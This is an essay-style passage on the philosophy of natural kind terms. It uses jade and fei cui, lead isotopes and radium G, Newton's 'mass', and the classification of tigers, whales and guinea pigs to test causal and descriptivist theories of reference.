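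LaPorte thinks the Chinese were in the same position as a visitor to Twin Earth. As the philosopher Neil Levy reports in his review of LaPorte's book, carvers had worked nephrite for thousands of years and recognised at once that jadeite was another mineral. On Putnam's theory they should have refused to call it jade, but after a period of debate and uncertainty they extended the word to it. Their ignorance of chemistry does not affect LaPorte's argument, because a speaker who uses "jade" for one kind of stone, whatever its inner nature, has a reason not to apply the word to any stone known to be of another kind. Ji Yun's remark fits this account well, because it describes a time when people did not fully accept the Burmese stone as jade.

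On the third reading, no decision was needed. Barnes writes that *yù* traditionally meant beautiful stones worth making into ornaments and ritual objects. Liu and colleagues count agate, lapis lazuli and turquoise as *yù*, and say that a *yù* should be beautiful, tough enough for intricate carving and able to take a reasonable polish. Jadeite has all these qualities, so it may have been *yù* as soon as it arrived, whatever its microstructure.

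In 1989 the Chinese geologist Wen Guang complained that the word *yù* had originally meant only tremolite, the main mineral in most nephrite, and that people had broadened it until it meant nothing. He and Jing Zhichun later analysed 268 Neolithic objects that archaeologists had reported as jade. Of these, 204 (76%) were nephrite, and the rest were made of 21 other rocks and minerals. These figures suggest that Neolithic carvers preferred nephrite and may have been able to recognise it. They are weak evidence of what the word meant, because modern archaeologists chose the label and the carvers left no writing.

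Ji Yun's remark may also help reconcile the second and third readings. He used "jade" in the name of Lantian stone but contrasted *fei cui* with "real jade". This suggests that *yù* had a broad use for fine stones in general and a stricter use for the traditional ones. The Burmese stone could then have been *yù* in the broad sense from the start and gained higher status later. One remark cannot show that speakers kept these two senses apart, and a survey of how Qing writers used *yù* would be better evidence. But on either LaPorte's reading or the broad one, Chinese speakers called stones of different composition *yù* and did not consider this a mistake.

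### Vague until refined

LaPorte uses jade to support the general thesis that kind terms are vague until scientists refine them. By "vague" he means that the terms have open texture, not that they have blurred edges like "bald". On his view, scientists can discover that the old word left some cases undecided, but they cannot discover whether it covered those cases all along.

LaPorte's examples include the monotremes, such as the platypus, which lay eggs but feed their young on milk. He thinks that when zoologists learned about these animals, excluding them from the mammals because they lay eggs would have been just as correct as including them. His view still rules out many classifications, since no refinement of "rodent" could make a whale one. It also allows for progress, because a sentence that was neither clearly true nor clearly false before the refinement may be clearly true after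 it, and scientists by then know more about both the old and new uses of the word.

LaPorte compares topaz with ruby. People originally used "topaz" only for a yellow stone, but when they found blue stones with essentially the same microstructure, they called those topaz too. They kept "ruby" for red stones, although ruby has essentially the same microstructure as sapphire. Both are corundum, a crystalline aluminium oxide. "Sapphire" once meant blue corundum and now covers every colour except red. LaPorte concludes that sharing a microstructure is not enough to make a word apply, and jade shows that one word can cover stones with different microstructures.

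A defender of the microstructure answer could say that "topaz" was a natural kind term and "ruby" never was. That may be true, but we need evidence for it other than how people later used the words. Otherwise the theory could explain any outcome afterwards without having predicted it.

Earlier use of a word may not distinguish the two outcomes. In 1982 the American philosopher Mark Wilson imagined islanders who have never seen an aeroplane. If they first see one in flight, they call it a bird and go on to count aeroplanes as birds. If they first find one crashed in the jungle, with its crew living in the wreck, they think of it as a kind of house and do not call it a bird. In both cases they believe they are using "bird" as they always have. Their past use of the word is the same in both, so the difference seems to come from how they first encountered an aeroplane.

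Jadeite first became popular in China as a material for fine carving. Most jadeite mined today goes into bathroom tiles. If Burmese traders had first sold it to the Chinese as flooring, buyers might never have compared it with the stone that Confucius praised. The main difference from Wilson's case is that some Chinese speakers, unlike the islanders, noticed that the name was in question, as Ji Yun's remark shows.

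Levy is sympathetic to LaPorte but finds the jade example underdeveloped. He asks how much the distinction between nephrite and jadeite matters to the Chinese. If they mark it at least sometimes, he thinks, their calling both stones jade need not refute Kripke and Putnam any more than our calling koalas "bears" does. The history since then gives his objection some support, because Chinese speakers have a separate word for the Burmese stone, *fei cui*, and usually say it without adding *yù*. But people who call koalas bears will generally admit, if asked, that koalas are not really bears. Liu and colleagues say that *fei cui* definitely belongs to the category of *yù*, and they don't mention speakers making a similar admission about it.

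A chemist could also object that "jade" and "ruby" are jewellers' words, and that jewellers' habits tell us little about scientific terms, because chemists have their own formulas and systematic names. This objection helps defend the microstructure answer for terms such as "aluminium oxide", but not for "water" and "gold", which Putnam chose because they were everyday words long before chemists used them.

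John Dupré, who defends promiscuous realism, also reviewed LaPorte's book and praised its history of jade for showing how much what a word comes to mean depends on circumstances. But he doubts that people consistently tend to make their concepts less vague, or that doing so would always be good. The later history of jadeite supports him, since laboratories still disagree about what to call it.

### The second split

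Damour took his green stone for a single mineral, but it was a rock, a mass of crystals that may belong to several minerals. In 1930 the French mineralogist Alfred Lacroix distinguished jadeite, the mineral, from jadeitite, the rock in which it is the essential constituent. The gem trade ignored him and went on calling the rock jadeite. In 1984 the Hong Kong gemmologist Ouyang Chiu Mei reported that some samples also contained kosmochlor, and later researchers found omphacite in many more. The three minerals all belong to the pyroxene group:

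- Jadeite is NaAlSi2O6.
- Kosmochlor is NaCrSi2O6, with chromium in place of aluminium.
- Omphacite is (Ca,Na)(Mg,Fe,Al)Si2O6, with calcium in place of some of the sodium, and magnesium and iron in place of some of the aluminium.

These replacements can happen to any degree. As chromium replaces aluminium in jadeite, the stone becomes a deeper green, and eventually the mineral counts as kosmochlor. Jadeite and kosmochlor are not separated by a gap, as chlorine and argon are, so mineralogists have to choose where one ends and the other begins.

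The mixture can also be too fine for ordinary laboratory tests. Liu and colleagues describe a polished stone, vivid green and about eleven millimetres long, that looked the same all over. Under infrared light, however, the top gave the spectrum of jadeite, the bottom that of omphacite and the side a mixture of both. An electron microscope then showed that the surface was mainly omphacite, with small veins and patches of jadeite. They also examined a bead that they believe comes from the Qing court. Earlier analyses had suggested that it was jadeite, but it too was mostly omphacite. Some of the "jadeite" that made the stone fashionable in China may therefore have been largely omphacite.

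On 1 July 2023 the Bangkok laboratory Lotus Gemology replaced "jadeite" on its reports with *fei cui*, a name for any gem rock composed mainly of jadeite, omphacite, kosmochlor or a mixture of them. It argues that a rock should not share the name of a mineral, just as jewellers say "lapis lazuli" and not "lazurite", and that no test can measure the composition of a whole stone without destroying it. A laboratory could instead name each stone after its most common mineral, but this could take many tests. One group of researchers proposed testing at least twenty points on each specimen, or two thousand tests for a necklace of a hundred beads, and the results would still describe only the surface.

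Lotus Gemology has a stake in the broad name. Its co-founder Richard Hughes co-wrote *Broken Bangle*, whose sponsors include a leading supplier of *fei cui* and the Gemmological Association of Hong Kong, which promotes the term. The broad name spares laboratories much difficult testing, and the book says that traders could benefit from a name most buyers already know. It also suggests that detailed testing would mainly profit laboratories, so those who favor it may have a stake too. The mineralogy also has support from outside Lotus. Gems & Gemology's *Jadeite With High Albite Content* (2015) describes 29 bangles tested by another laboratory and likewise treats jadeite jade as a rock that may contain several minerals.

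Other bodies have drawn different conclusions from the same mineralogy. The Hong Kong gemmological association's standard, GAHK (2016), defines *fei cui* as a family name for jadeite jade, kosmochlor jade and omphacite jade. An international committee of laboratories keeps separate names for these three and for nephrite jade, according to Gemmology Today's *Fei Cui*. The American gem institute GIA states the type of jade in its results and puts *fei cui* in the comments (GIA, *Providing comprehensive details to the trade and consumers*). National Jeweler's *GIA Announces Enhanced Jade Report* gives the institute's definition of jade, which covers nephrite, jadeite and, "under certain conditions, green omphacite". Since June 2025 the American company Mason-Kay has printed a statement about *fei cui* on its jadeite reports but still calls them jadeite reports, according to National Jeweler's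 *Mason-Kay Jade Adds 'Fei Cui' to Jade Reports* (2025).

A draft of the *Jade Guide* (2026) from CIBJO, the world jewellery confederation, recognises that many people in China and elsewhere in the East consider the collective name consistent with modern gemmology, but takes no official position on replacing "jadeite". It also warns that testing can cost too much for cheaper stones. The choice of name therefore depends partly on how much buyers will pay for testing. A collector, or a machine instructed to gather jadeite, could accept a stone under one laboratory's report and reject it under another's.

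China has national standards for the stone, but translation hides part of the dispute. An English catalogue lists the one in force since March 2010 as Standardization Administration of China's *Jadeite grading* (2009), while Liu and colleagues refer to a Fei Cui National Standard. They say that Chinese rules do not require a detailed analysis of composition. The national standard stresses, however, that the stone should have "arts & crafts value", to stop people from selling rock of less than gem quality as *fei cui*. Of two pieces with the same minerals in the same proportions, one could therefore count as *fei cui* and the other not, if a carver would want only the first.

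## Lead and its isotopes: what pointing at a sample leaves open

Suppose a Roman plumber gave lead its name by pointing at a grey lump. On the causal picture, the word then applied to everything of the same kind as the lump. But the lump belonged to many kinds. It was lead, a metal, a solid and a mixture of isotopes of different weights. The plumber could have pointed in the same way to name any of these.

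Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the question is why the plumber named the lump as lead and not as metal. According to Jutronić's *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions* (2019), the philosopher Kim Sterelny coined the term in 1983. The problem matters most when scientists discover a distinction that nobody had in mind when the word was introduced, as happened with "lead" in 1913.

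### Adding a description

Sterelny and Michael Devitt proposed that the namer must think of the sample under some general heading, such as "animal" or "material object". If the plumber meant "this sort of metal", he was not naming solids in general. The heading need not single out lead, because he identifies the particular metal by pointing at the sample.

This compromise brings back some of the trouble that descriptions caused. Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, notes that people could name the platypus while wrongly believing that it was not a mammal. Under the compromise, a namer whose heading was wrong might name nothing. The heading "metal" is also too broad to settle the 1913 case, since an element, a single isotope and a particular mixture of isotopes can all be sorts of metal. Devitt later wondered whether the problem belonged more to psychology than to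 philosophy.

Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher offered a more exact rule in 2000, which Schloeder, in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, quotes in full. For gold, it works roughly like this:

1. The community has samples, such as rings and nuggets.
2. It also has foils, which are things it wants the word to exclude, such as silver, copper and fool's gold.
3. It has a list of properties, such as being yellow, malleable and ductile. Every sample has all of them, and every foil lacks at least one.
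4. "Gold" refers to whatever has the inner constitution that helps cause each of these properties in each sample and that none of the foils has.

The full cause of a ring's malleability includes many things, such as electrons, but silver has electrons too, so the foils rule them out. It is harder to explain why "gold" names the element and not an isotope. Natural gold has only one isotope, whose atoms have 79 protons and 118 neutrons, so the samples alone are not enough to tell which one the word names. The fourth step settles this by keeping only what helps cause every property on the list. Neutrons add to gold's weight but make almost no difference to its colour or malleability, so this step excludes them and leaves the 79 protons.

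The namers have to guess that their samples share a constitution, and if they are wrong, the word fails to refer. This seems too strict for "jade". On this view, someone who introduced the word by pointing at a tray of nephrite and jadeite might have named nothing, yet people plainly do talk about jade.

### Causes alone

Other philosophers think the namer needs no description. Richard Miller argued in 1992 that a sample has its effects because of the kinds it belongs to. Someone who meets a kangaroo gains the ability to recognise kangaroos. If the animal had been a different marsupial, they would have learned to recognise that marsupial instead. Miller concludes that the word names the kind that produced the ability.

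Jutronić objects that people can name things they could not reliably recognise again. She adds that a kangaroo is also a marsupial, so the namer still has to think of the animal as one or the other.

Deutsch (2021), in *Is There a “Qua Problem” for a Purely Causal Account of Reference*, calls the qua problem an illusion. When hot acid breaks a glass beaker, nobody finds it mysterious that the heat rather than the acidity caused the break. Likewise, Deutsch thinks that if Adam meets an elephant in a forest and names it, its being an elephant, rather than its being loud, causes him to name it.

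Papic replies that an effect usually depends on many properties at once. The beaker would not have broken if the glass had been thicker. Adam would not have named the elephant if it had been microscopic or on the other side of the world. We can accept several causes of a breakage, but a word needs one referent. Which properties make a difference also depends on Adam's intentions. If he had decided to call the next animal he saw an "elephant", he would have given a mouse the same name, so the animal's being an elephant would have made no difference.

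J. T. Reinikainen (2024) tries to reduce the many causes to one. Schloeder reports that, for Reinikainen, a word names whatever has the sample's "super-explanatory" property, which explains many of the sample's other properties and why they occur together. A cat's genes and ancestry explain its whiskers, its hunting and its charm, whereas being a mammal explains much less. For gold, the property would presumably be its atomic number.

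But if we should choose a narrower kind because it explains more, it seems we should choose the isotope over the element. Gold feels heavy partly because of its neutrons, which make up more than half its mass, so the proton and neutron numbers together explain more than the proton number alone. Reinikainen could answer that the protons already explain most of what anyone notices about gold, but he would then need to say why explaining most of it is enough.

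### Radium G

By 1911, chemists studying radioactivity knew of substances that differed in atomic weight and radiation but could not be separated by any chemical process. Two rules that Kasimir Fajans and the English chemist Frederick Soddy published in 1913 helped explain them. An atom that emits an alpha particle loses four units of weight and moves two places back in the periodic table. An atom that emits a beta particle moves one place forward and keeps almost the same weight. An atom that emits one alpha and two beta particles therefore returns to its original place, four units lighter.

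Radium has an atomic weight of about 226 and emits five alpha particles on its way to a stable end product, then called radium G. The end product should therefore weigh

226 − (5 × 4) = 206.

By the two rules, radium G belongs in the same place as lead. But chemists listed the atomic weight of lead as 207.1.

Soddy (1913), in *The Radio-elements and the Periodic Law*, predicted that the end products of all the radioactive series would be inseparable from lead, "that is, should be 'lead'". He mentioned that the chemist Alexander Russell had told him a year earlier that radium's end product was not lead but a different element inseparable from it. Soddy explained lead's listed atomic weight by supposing that common lead was a mixture. If half came from thorium and weighed about 208.5, and half came from uranium by way of radium and weighed 206, the average would be 207.25.

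Later that year Soddy instead counted substances that shared a place in the periodic table as different elements. In a review reprinted in Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, he wrote that ten places in the table held "over forty distinct elements", and he introduced the terms "isotopic elements" and "isotopes" for those that shared a place. In a December letter to *Nature*, he still wrote of "different elements occupying the same place". Chemists today would say that each place holds one element, which may have several isotopes.

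Russell could call radium G a new element and Soddy could call it lead while both accepted the same measurements. A later lecture by Soddy, printed in Scientific American's *The Complexity of the Chemical Elements*, reports that lead from uranium ores was less dense than common lead in proportion to its lower atomic weight, so its atoms took up the same space. The spectra looked identical. Kragh (2011), in *The isotope effect*, describes Niels Bohr's calculation that the wavelengths of two kinds of lead should differ by about three parts in a hundred million. Experiments at the time could rule out only differences larger than one part in a million.

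### Did the word already cover it?

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945. He imagined a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for it but gave off a new sort of radiation. He thought the existing meaning of "gold" would not settle whether this was gold, and that we can never rule out such surprises. Physicists had already made something similar. When neutrons strike ordinary gold, some of its atoms become gold-198, which chemists call gold because, although it is radioactive, it behaves chemically like any other gold.

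A word can have open texture without having blurred edges like those of "bald". For example, "mother" turned out to have open texture when doctors learned to transfer embryos, so that one woman could provide the egg and another could carry the child. Neither woman is halfway along a scale from mothers to non-mothers. Speakers had never needed to distinguish the two roles when using the word.

Schloeder argues that "lead" was in the same condition in 1913, and that the causal theory cannot allow for this. The argument has four premises:

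1. If there is a fact about whether radium G is lead, scientists ought to discover it and not decide it.
2. The scientists of the time proceeded as they ought.
3. If "lead" refers to everything with a particular inner constitution, there is a fact about whether radium G is lead.
4. "Lead" refers to everything with a particular inner constitution.

Premises 3 and 4 imply that there was a fact about radium G. By premise 1, scientists ought to have discovered it, and by premise 2 they did. Schloeder thinks they made a decision instead. The two ways of speaking coexisted for about ten years before "isotopes of an element" became dominant, apparently because chemists found it convenient. Schloeder finds no sign that anyone debated what an element or lead "really" was. One of the premises must then be false, and Schloeder rejects the fourth, the causal theory's account of a successful baptism.

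The claim that there was no debate is too strong. Nye (2015) describes how Fajans disputed the view of Friedrich Paneth and George de Hevesy that isotopes are chemically identical. Ida Noddack later proposed treating isotopes as separate elements. If chemists settled on one element per place in the periodic table partly because of evidence about how isotopes behave, their choice was less arbitrary than Schloeder suggests. But a good reason to adopt a use of a word does not show that the word already had that use. None of these chemists seems to have based an argument on what plumbers had meant by "lead".

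### How a causal theorist can reply

A causal theorist could appeal to Kripke's remark that speakers with badly mixed samples may say there are two kinds of gold or drop the word. Common lead is mixed in this way, if isotopes count as kinds. Lead-208 makes up just over half its atoms, and lead-206 and lead-207 each make up between a fifth and a quarter. The theorist could therefore say that the baptism of lead partly failed, leaving chemists free to decide how to use the word.

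Schloeder answers that Kripke allows such decisions only where the samples did not share one kind. The theory of successful baptisms then does not cover "lead". This answer is convincing, and the problem for the causal theory extends beyond "lead", because most elements occur in nature as mixtures of isotopes. Gold, Kripke's own example, is an exception.

Another reply is that the samples were not mixed, because the relevant kind was the element. Stanford and Kitcher's rule supports this. If the listed properties include softness, colour and a low melting point, the constitution that helps to cause them all is having 82 protons, as radium G does. The composition of the samples also supports it, because radium G is lead-206, and if that was not lead, nearly a quarter of the atoms in every Roman pipe were not lead. By contrast, the samples of water that people named contained hardly any heavy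 water.

This makes Russell's description look less natural but does not rule it out. Air is mostly nitrogen, but a flask of pure nitrogen is not a flask of air. Likewise, if "lead" named the usual mixture of isotopes, a lump of pure lead-206 would be an ingredient of lead and not lead itself. A similar question arises for a diamond made only of carbon-13.

A referee of Schloeder's paper suggested that Soddy and Russell disagreed about the technical word "element", and that the everyday word "lead" kept its old reference throughout. Schloeder responds that it seems just as unsettled whether the everyday word applies to radium G. If causal theorists separated the two words, they would also have to give up their claim that chemists can tell the rest of us what our words refer to.

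The best reply is to deny premise 1. Suppose that "lead" did cover radium G in 1912, and that chemists had then followed Russell. The sentence "radium G is lead" would have gone from true to false. Schloeder objects that scientists would have redefined a word to get rid of an inconvenient fact. But every atom of radium G would still have had 82 protons and a weight of 206, and chemists could have said so in their new vocabulary. Similarly, no geographical fact changed when the name "Madagascar" shifted from part of the mainland to an island. Scientists ought to discover what radium G is like, but they may still decide to change what they call it. Schloeder thinks this separates meaning from fact so widely that the causal theory has no point, but it separates them no further than any other change of meaning does.

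The argument therefore does not refute the causal theory. Soddy's usage is better evidence for open texture than the argument built on it. He knew as much about these substances as anyone at the time, yet within a year he both called the end products "lead" and wrote of different elements in one place in the periodic table. He did not treat either description as a mistake.

LaPorte accepts that scientists make such decisions but thinks the causal theory of reference can survive them, because a word may refer to a kind whose boundary is vague until someone refines it. Schloeder replies that the problem with "lead" was not vagueness. Even if a machine had checked a sample atom by atom and confirmed that all of it was chemically inseparable from lead, Soddy still would not have known whether to call it lead. This reply works against the appeal to vague boundaries, but not against a causal theorist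 who says only that the word's reference was undecided between several candidates, each with a sharp boundary.

### Newton's "mass"

The American philosopher Hartry Field worked out such a view in 1973. Newton used the word "mass" for what he took to be one quantity. In Einstein's theory of relativity, two quantities have a claim to the name. A body's rest mass, m₀, is the same at every speed. Its relativistic mass, m, increases with its speed v:

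m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. At 30 kilometres per second, about the speed at which the Earth goes round the Sun, the two differ by only five parts in a billion, so Newton had no reason to distinguish them.

Field proposes that Newton's word "mass" partially referred to each of two quantities, rest mass and relativistic mass. A sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and neither true nor false otherwise. Field rejects the simpler answers that the word referred to only one of these quantities or to nothing.

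| Claim | Of relativistic mass | Of rest mass | Newton's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a given speed, a body with more mass takes more force to accelerate. | true | true | true |
| Momentum is mass times velocity. | true | false | neither |
| A body keeps the same mass when it speeds up. | false | true | neither |
| A body loses mass when it speeds up. | false | false | false |

No single quantity makes both the second and third claims true, although Newton's physics needs both. On Field's account, Newton could still say many true things about mass, and later physicists could make the word precise without finding that he had meant their quantity all along. Most physicists now use "mass" for rest mass.

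We can treat "lead" in the same way. Before 1913 it may have partially referred to both the element with 82 protons and the usual mixture of its isotopes. If so, "lead is soft" was true, because it holds for both, and "radium G is lead" was neither true nor false, because it holds only for the element. Chemists later made the word precise by choosing the element. On this view, samples and causes limit what a word can refer to but may leave more than one candidate.

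Schloeder objects that Field's account still settles too much. If "radium G is lead" was neither true nor false, that is itself a fact, and scientists who respect it should perhaps have dropped the word as unsuitable for naming an element. But physicists kept "mass" when they found that it was undecided between two quantities, and they did not ignore any fact by doing so. Schloeder's own view also implies such a fact, since it holds that the earlier meaning of "lead" left open whether radium G was lead. Field's account is limited in a different way, because it needs a list of candidates, and nobody could have written the list for "lead" before chemists knew that atoms of one element can differ in weight.

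## Whales, guinea pigs and tigers: kinds without a single hidden structure

Every gold atom has 79 protons. Kripke and Putnam hoped that something similar would be true of tigers, but biologists know of no gene sequence that all tigers and only tigers must have. Any two tigers differ at many places in their DNA, and most of the DNA that all tigers share is also found in lions. A laboratory can identify a tiger from a blood sample by looking for sequences typical of tigers. But if two tigers had a cub with a mutation in one of those sequences, the cub would still be a tiger.

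Better samples would not remove this variation. Natural selection works on inherited differences between members of a species, so a species without them could not evolve by selection. New species also form gradually, through populations intermediate between the old species and the new one, whereas no element is intermediate between chlorine and argon.

### Properties that occur together

Tigers still support predictions. A vet who has treated ten of them knows a good deal about the eleventh. To explain how this is possible without a shared essence, the American philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that species are homeostatic property clusters. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, defines such a kind by two things:

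1. a cluster of properties that often occur together, though a member may lack some of them;
2. the mechanisms that make them occur together, which he calls homeostatic, a word biologists use for processes such as those that keep body temperature steady.

For tigers, the cluster includes stripes, great size, solitary hunting and a pregnancy of a little over three months. Several mechanisms hold it together:

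- *Interbreeding.* Tigers mate with other tigers, which spreads genes between populations and stops them from drifting apart. Boyd thinks this is why biologists mention interbreeding when they define species.
- *Common descent.* Cubs inherit their genes from parents that had most of the cluster.
- *Development.* One gene can affect several traits, and tigresses raise their cubs in similar ways.
- *Selection.* A tiger that is easy for deer to see, or too weak to bring one down, will probably leave fewer cubs.

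A tiger born without stripes has most of the other properties, and the usual mechanisms produced it, so it is still a tiger.

Some descriptivists also speak of clusters, by which they mean properties that speakers associate with a word. The properties in Boyd's clusters occur together because of causes in the world, which speakers may know nothing about. Scientists have to discover which properties and mechanisms count, and how much. Boyd thinks that the more we use a kind to predict and explain, the more its definition should depend on facts about the world. The definition of "gene" should therefore contain little convention, while that of "fish fork" can be largely arbitrary.

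The account does not settle how to classify some animals, such as members of a population halfway to becoming a new species. Boyd does not consider this a defect, because a definition that drew a sharp line there would hide the intermediate populations through which species form.

### Ancestry or genes

Many biologists would define kinds by just one of the mechanisms on the list, common descent. They recognise only clades, groups that consist of an ancestor and all its descendants. LaPorte holds that descent from a particular ancestral group is the essence of such a kind, according to Dupré's review of his book. If he is right, an animal that evolved separately on another planet would not be a tiger, even if it had a tiger's genes, whereas an atom with 79 protons is gold wherever it formed.

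Dupré objects that single-celled organisms often pass genes sideways to unrelated organisms, so their history does not form a neat tree of descent. Because most living things are single-celled, this is a serious problem for ancestry as a general account of biological kinds, but it hardly affects tigers. He also finds LaPorte's essences "toothless", because LaPorte does not think that an individual animal must have the essence of its kind.

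Michael Devitt has defended a more traditional kind of essence. In *Resurrecting Biological Essentialism* (2008) he argued that the essence of a species is at least partly intrinsic, meaning that it lies inside the members, mostly in their genes. For example, Indian rhinoceroses have one horn and African ones have two. Ancestry can explain how this difference arose, but Devitt also wants to know what makes an Indian rhinoceros grow one horn, and the answer must mention something inside the animal. He adds that interbreeding and ancestry explain what makes a group a species, not what makes an animal a member of one particular species.

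Devitt is right that explanations of horns and stripes have to mention genes. But we can explain why tigers generally have stripes by saying that most tigers have genes that produce them. This does not imply that an animal needs those genes to be a tiger. Devitt can allow different tigers to have different parts of the essence, but his view is then hard to distinguish from a cluster account restricted to genes. He has since argued that essences are also partly historical.

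Two imaginary animals show where the accounts differ:

| What makes an animal a tiger | A cub of two tigers that lacks many typical tiger genes | An animal with tiger genes that evolved on another planet |
|---|---|---|
| Inner essence alone | only if it has enough of the essence | yes |
| Ancestry | yes | no |
| Property cluster | probably, if it has enough of the cluster | undecided, since it has the properties but a separate history |

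### Who chooses the mechanism?

Boyd wrote his 1991 paper partly to answer the philosopher Ian Hacking, whom he took to believe that people, not nature, put things into clusters. Hacking (1991) replied in *On Boyd* that he had only mentioned that thesis and that Boyd had quoted him out of context. He welcomed Boyd's account of clusters and called it the best recent contribution to the subject.

Hacking had doubts about how far Boyd wanted to extend the account. Boyd thought it also covered social kinds, provided that they help us explain things. Hacking answered that people respond to being classified. A diagnosis may change how someone behaves, and the classification may then have to change to fit. Tigers do not respond to how we classify them. Hacking also thought that natural kinds are distinguished less by how we reason about them than by what we do with them, such as "melting and breeding,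 mining and cultivating".

Hacking later became more sceptical, and in 2007 he wrote that "there is no such thing as the class of natural kinds". *Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds* (2019) replies that a theory of natural kinds can still be worth having if it attends to scientists' various reasons for their classifications.

The American philosopher Carl Craver raised a more direct difficulty for Boyd in 2009. If mechanisms define kinds, someone has to decide which mechanism matters, where it begins and ends, and when two mechanisms are of the same type. Craver argued that human interests partly settle these questions. If so, kinds on the cluster account depend partly on human choices, which the account was supposed to exclude.

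Taylor (2019), in *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears*, describes the bears of Alaska's Admiralty, Baranof and Chichagof islands as descended from female polar bears and male brown bears. They have brown fur, live as brown bears do and can mate with both. A biologist who wants to know how brown fur and polar bear DNA came together in one population has to consider all the bears that exchange genes, and Taylor thinks this puts polar, brown and island bears in one species. A biologist who studies how bears adapt to life on sea ice will group the island bears with brown bears instead. Taylor concludes that both classifications are legitimate because each is useful for its purpose.

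The first grouping is open to question because Taylor's own definition requires populations to exchange genes fairly freely, and hybrids of polar and brown bears are rare in the wild. A biologist could therefore apply the interbreeding test and still count two species. But the example does show that interests play a limited role. A biologist's interests determine which question the biologist asks, but not which bears have interbred or which can live on sea ice.

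Khalidi's encyclopedia entry *Natural Kinds* (2024) mentions accounts that avoid choosing a mechanism by requiring only that a kind's properties be causally connected in some way. Clarke's *Kind concepts as idealised models* (2025) instead treats kind concepts as models that scientists build to help us navigate the world.

Dupré's promiscuous realism holds that real groupings can cut across each other. It gives interests a role in classification without making kinds any less real. He thinks onions may be a real class, because there are objective facts about which plants are good for flavouring stews, even though biologists have no reason to group those plants together. But Dupré (1999) thinks biologists should share one general classification for reference.

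### Were whales ever fish?

Kripke thought scientists had discovered that whales are mammals, not fish. LaPorte (2003) presents this as the received view in the book chapter *Biological Kind Term Reference and the Discovery of Essence*. But he thinks scientists made the sentence "whales are mammals, not fish" true by refining words that had been vague.

Biology supports the claim that whales are mammals much better than the claim that they are not fish. Mammals are a clade that includes whales. But Dupré argues in *Are Whales Fish?* that nothing in biology prevents whales from also being fish, since "fish" is not a scientific term. A shark and a salmon are barely more closely related to each other than either is to a lamprey. Some tuna are warm-blooded, so the dictionary definition, "cold-blooded vertebrates with gills", leaves out some of the animals it is meant to cover.

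Taylor rejects this argument from definitions, because few biological groups have strict definitions, but reaches the same conclusion from ancestry. The last common ancestor of all fish was also an ancestor of every four-limbed animal. Fish are therefore not a clade, and any clade that included all fish would also include whales and humans. Taylor infers that biology does not settle whether whales are fish. Biologists do not classify whales as fish, but that is different from classifying them as non-fish, just as science's lack of a category for beautiful paintings does not show that *The Last Supper* is ugly.

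If biologists did not discover that whales are not fish, and people instead changed how they use the word, then calling a whale a fish before the change may not have been a mistake. Suppose a sailor said in 1700 that the whale is the largest fish. On Kripke's view, the sailor was wrong. On LaPorte's, the remark was neither clearly true nor clearly false. Dupré thinks it was true, since whales were fish then. He thinks they are not fish now because nearly all educated speakers refuse to call them fish.

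Evidence from the time before usage settled supports Dupré over Kripke. The eighteenth-century writer Oliver Goldsmith listed the whale, the limpet, the tortoise and the oyster as creatures that people called fishes, and concluded that "it is wisest for us to conform". He evidently knew that these animals differed greatly and did not think this made the name wrong. The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus still placed whales among the fish in 1756, as Taylor notes, and moved them to the mammals two years later.

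In 1818 a New York court had to decide whether whale oil counted as fish oil under a law that imposed a fee. The jury heard a leading naturalist testify that whales are not fish, but still found that whale oil was fish oil. Well-informed people disagreed, and an official body settled the matter for a practical purpose, as we should expect if the facts left speakers a choice. But a jury interpreting a commercial law may give a word a special sense, and Dupré says he has not studied the word's historical usage. He is right about the sailor if "fish" was firmly established as a word for any water animal, but LaPorte's view fits better if naturalists already used it more narrowly.

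Taylor goes further and thinks we should drop the category of fish, since biologists have better groups and whalers need to know only about whales. This conclusion is hasty, because Taylor does not consider the anglers, cooks and people with fish allergies who also use the word. Rudolf Carnap, by contrast, thought zoologists had replaced the everyday concept with a more useful one.

### The guinea pig's brief exile

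Guinea pigs gnaw like other rodents, and zoologists had long classified them as rodents. In 1991 Graur, Hide and Li, in *Is the guinea-pig a rodent?*, compared protein sequences and inferred that the ancestors of guinea pigs had branched off before those of rats and mice separated from those of primates and even-toed hoofed animals. They proposed that, if this was right, guinea pigs and their relatives should form a separate order. In 1996 D'Erchia and colleagues compared the complete mitochondrial DNA of sixteen mammals and announced their conclusion in the title *The guinea-pig is not a rodent*. (Mitochondria are small structures in cells with their own DNA.)

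On the received view, these biologists would have discovered what rodents are, if their facts were right. LaPorte calls such conclusions stipulations. Given the 1991 tree, biologists could have restricted "rodent" to the relatives of rats and mice. They could also have kept the word for the traditional group and accepted that rodents, like fish, are not a clade. A third option was to enlarge the group until it was a clade, but LaPorte does not allow "rodent" to cover whales. The enlarged group would have included primates and hoofed animals, and therefore whales, which descend from hoofed animals.

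The supposed facts turned out to be wrong. A 1997 reanalysis of the sixteen sequences found that the original method used too simple a model of evolution. Some sites in DNA change much faster than others, and researchers using a model that ignores this can miss repeated changes and mistake chance similarities for signs of kinship. Models that allowed for different rates fitted the data far better, and under them the data no longer ruled out a single origin for all rodents.

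The claim survived for a while. *Complete mitochondrial DNA sequence of the fat dormouse, Glis glis* (1998) compared 23 mammals and again separated guinea pigs from rats and mice, with bootstrap values of up to 95%. A bootstrap value is the percentage of times the same grouping appears when researchers repeatedly resample their data. A high value shows that the result does not depend on a few DNA sites, but a faulty model can produce the same wrong grouping every time.

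In *Congruent mammalian trees from mitochondrial and nuclear genes using Bayesian methods* (2004), Reyes, Gissi and colleagues, a group that included three of the 1996 team, found that mitochondrial trees agreed closely with trees built from genes in the cell nucleus. *Rodent phylogeny revised* (2009) places guinea pigs firmly among the rodents, and *Comparative Anatomy of the Bony Labyrinth (Inner Ear) of Placental Mammals* (2013) calls the analyses that had excluded them from that group outdated.

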